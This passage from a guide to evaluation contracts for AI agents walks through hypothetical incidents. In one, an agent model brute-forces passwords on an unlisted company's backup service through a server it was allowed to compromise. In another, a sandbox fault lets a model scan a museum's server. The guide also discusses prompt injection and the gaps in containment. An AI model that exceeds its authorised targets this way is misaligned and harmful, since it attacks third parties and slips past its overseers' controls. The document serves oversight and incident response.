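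The phrase "whatever caused the model to act" in clause 5 matters because the American practices define an incident more narrowly, as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them, the practices treat the action as instructed, and therefore not as an incident. This definition suits the study of agents that depart from their task by themselves, but it is a poor trigger for an emergency stop, because the owner of the attacked system suffers the same damage whether or not anyone instructed the agent. National Law Review predicts that the definition will shape future contracts, so evaluators should check that no stop clause uses it.

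### An agent contacts an unlisted address

On Thursday 25 February, in stage three, Alder's model breaks into the shop's server, which it is allowed to do. There it finds a username for another company's backup service, which is not on the list.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | On the shop's server, the agent starts a program that guesses a password for the backup service every ten seconds. |
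| 02:15 | A monitor reading the transcript pauses the run and pages Tarn's duty officer. |
| 02:19 | The officer confirms the contact, stops the run for good and pauses all other stage-three runs of both models. |
| 02:22 | Cordon disconnects the agent's machine and copies its contents. |
| 02:31 | The shop's duty contact takes the server offline, which ends the guessing. |
| 02:50 | Tarn tells Alder what happened. It tells Birch only that one of the target servers has a fault. |
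| 03:10 | Tarn gives the backup company's emergency line the time, the source address and the username. |
| Friday, 14:00 | Stage three resumes after a repair. |

The gateway controls only traffic leaving the sandbox, so it did not block the guesses, which came from the shop's server. Any test that lets an agent take over a real machine has this weakness. The owner of that machine has to block its outgoing connections, and the shop had left one open for backups.

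The program made about 100 guesses in 17 minutes, none of them correct, and it kept running for the last 12 minutes after the agent had stopped. Lu warns that an evaluator can shut down only what it still controls, and here only the shop could end the attack quickly. The schedule therefore requires the owner to have someone on duty whenever a model is running.

The shop then blocks all outgoing connections from the server. To check the repair, Tarn replays the agent's recorded commands instead of running the model again, because the model might do something else the second time and leave the repair untested. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

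Tarn, Cordon, the shop and Alder agree to resume, and Birch agrees for its own model. Because the pause affected two weekdays, stage three now ends on Tuesday 2 March. Tarn's report lists the stopped run as interrupted and gives the reason. Alder's lawyers may want to keep its internal investigation legally privileged, but Tarn and Cordon hold their own copies of the logs and can share the relevant parts with the shop and the backup company.

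A weaker clause might read: "The evaluator shall promptly notify the provider of any incident, and the parties shall agree on appropriate measures." Suppose Tarn emails Alder at 02:40, someone at Alder reads the message at 08:40, and the two companies agree at 10:05 to stop the run and call the shop. By then the program has been guessing for 7 hours and 51 minutes and has made more than 2,800 guesses, even though both companies have kept to the contract.

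### A provider withdraws two days before the report

On 8 March, Tarn sends each provider the draft pages about that provider's model. Birch asks Tarn to remove a description of one of Birch's filters. This is on the list of permitted redactions, so Tarn removes the description and marks the gap. The deadline for further requests passes on 17 March.

The draft shows that Birch's model solved 22 of its 40 exercises in stage two (55 per cent) and Alder's solved 14 (35 per cent). At 16:00 on Monday 22 March, Birch withdraws its model, explaining that it released an update the previous Friday and that the results no longer describe its product.

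Tarn stops using the model that afternoon but still publishes the report on Wednesday, with both models' results. A notice beside Birch's results gives the date of the withdrawal and the version tested, and states that Tarn had finished all 100 planned runs and that Birch had known its scores for two weeks. Birch's reason for withdrawing may be honest, so Tarn prints Birch's explanation in full, says that Tarn has not tested the update, and offers to test it under a new schedule. Tarn leaves out the filter description, because a provider should not lose its legitimate secrets by withdrawing.

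Suppose the contract had said: "Either party may withdraw before publication, after which all results for the withdrawn model are confidential." Tarn would have to publish a report on Alder alone. Alder would have good reason to regret taking part, because readers would learn that its model solved 35 per cent of the exercises but not that the higher-scoring model had been withdrawn two days earlier.

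Birch could block the report without withdrawing, just by not answering Tarn's emails, if the contract counted every result as confidential, set no deadline for a reply and had a consent requirement like the one Reuters saw.

### A wrong configuration comes to light three months later

At 10:00 on Thursday 24 June, Cordon tells Tarn that version 3 of its simulated network had let some traffic through to the public internet. Cordon has just found the fault while preparing a test for another customer. It replaced that version in February for unrelated reasons.

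Tarn searches its run records and finds by noon that 24 of its stage-two runs, 12 for each model, used version 3 between 9 and 12 February. It then reads the network logs for those runs. In 22 runs, no traffic left the simulated network. In one of the other two, Alder's model downloaded an attack tool that it was supposed to write. In the other, on 10 February, Birch's model scanned a museum's web server. The scan had raised no alarm because a machine in the simulated network had the same address as the museum's server.

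At 16:00 Tarn confirms the scan and sends Alder and Birch the same notice, even though Birch withdrew in March. As SC Media's commentary recommends, the notice gives the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, whether any traffic went outside, and what evidence Tarn has checked and what is missing. Tarn warns the museum at 10:00 the next morning.

By then 135 days have passed since the scan, and the museum may have deleted its logs, so Tarn sends it the relevant part of the transcript. Delays on this scale happen in practice. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. He advises possible victims to keep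 their own logs for longer. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is sound.

Tarn publishes a correction on 1 July. Alder's run with the downloaded tool had succeeded, so removing it lowers Alder's score to 13 out of 39, or 33 per cent. Birch's model had failed the exercise in which it scanned the museum, so removing that exercise raises its score to 22 out of 39, or 56 per cent. Birch's model still has the higher score.

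Many contracts would have required none of this. For example, a contract might say, "The evaluator shall notify the provider of any incident affecting the provider's data during the term." That clause would not have applied, because the fault came to light after the term, in another customer's environment, and exposed no data of Alder's or Birch's. If Tarn and Cordon had also deleted their logs on 31 May, 90 days after the test, Tarn could still have identified the 24 runs from its short records, but not the two that had reached the internet. Nobody would have known to call the museum, and Tarn would have had to discard all 24 runs or publish a warning about them.

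### A checklist for an existing agreement

The May 2026 NIST workshop concluded that contracts need stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. For many existing agreements, the answer to several of these questions will probably be no. A yes should be based on a clause in the agreement, not an assurance in an email.

1. Does the agreement name the exact model version, the safeguards that are off and every system the model may attack?
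2. Can the provider, the evaluator and the environment operator each pause a dangerous run without asking anyone?
3. If a model contacts an unlisted system, must the evaluator stop the run, and must someone warn the owner within a day?
4. Is someone with the power to act on duty whenever a model is running, both at the evaluator and at each outside target?
5. Does the evaluator get lost time back?
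6. Can the evaluator publish finished results if the provider withdraws?
7. Can the provider remove only listed kinds of information from the report, and only before a deadline?
8. Can the evaluator tell which environment each run used, and must it report faults that it discovers later?
9. Will the logs still exist for as long as anyone might need them to investigate such a fault?
10. Do these terms prevail over the provider's public terms, and do the duties on faults and records survive the end of the agreement?

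If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the test puts people outside the contract at risk, so the parties should keep the model off the internet until they fix the clause. If the answer to a later question is no, the test can still be safe, but the evaluator should disclose the missing right in its report.
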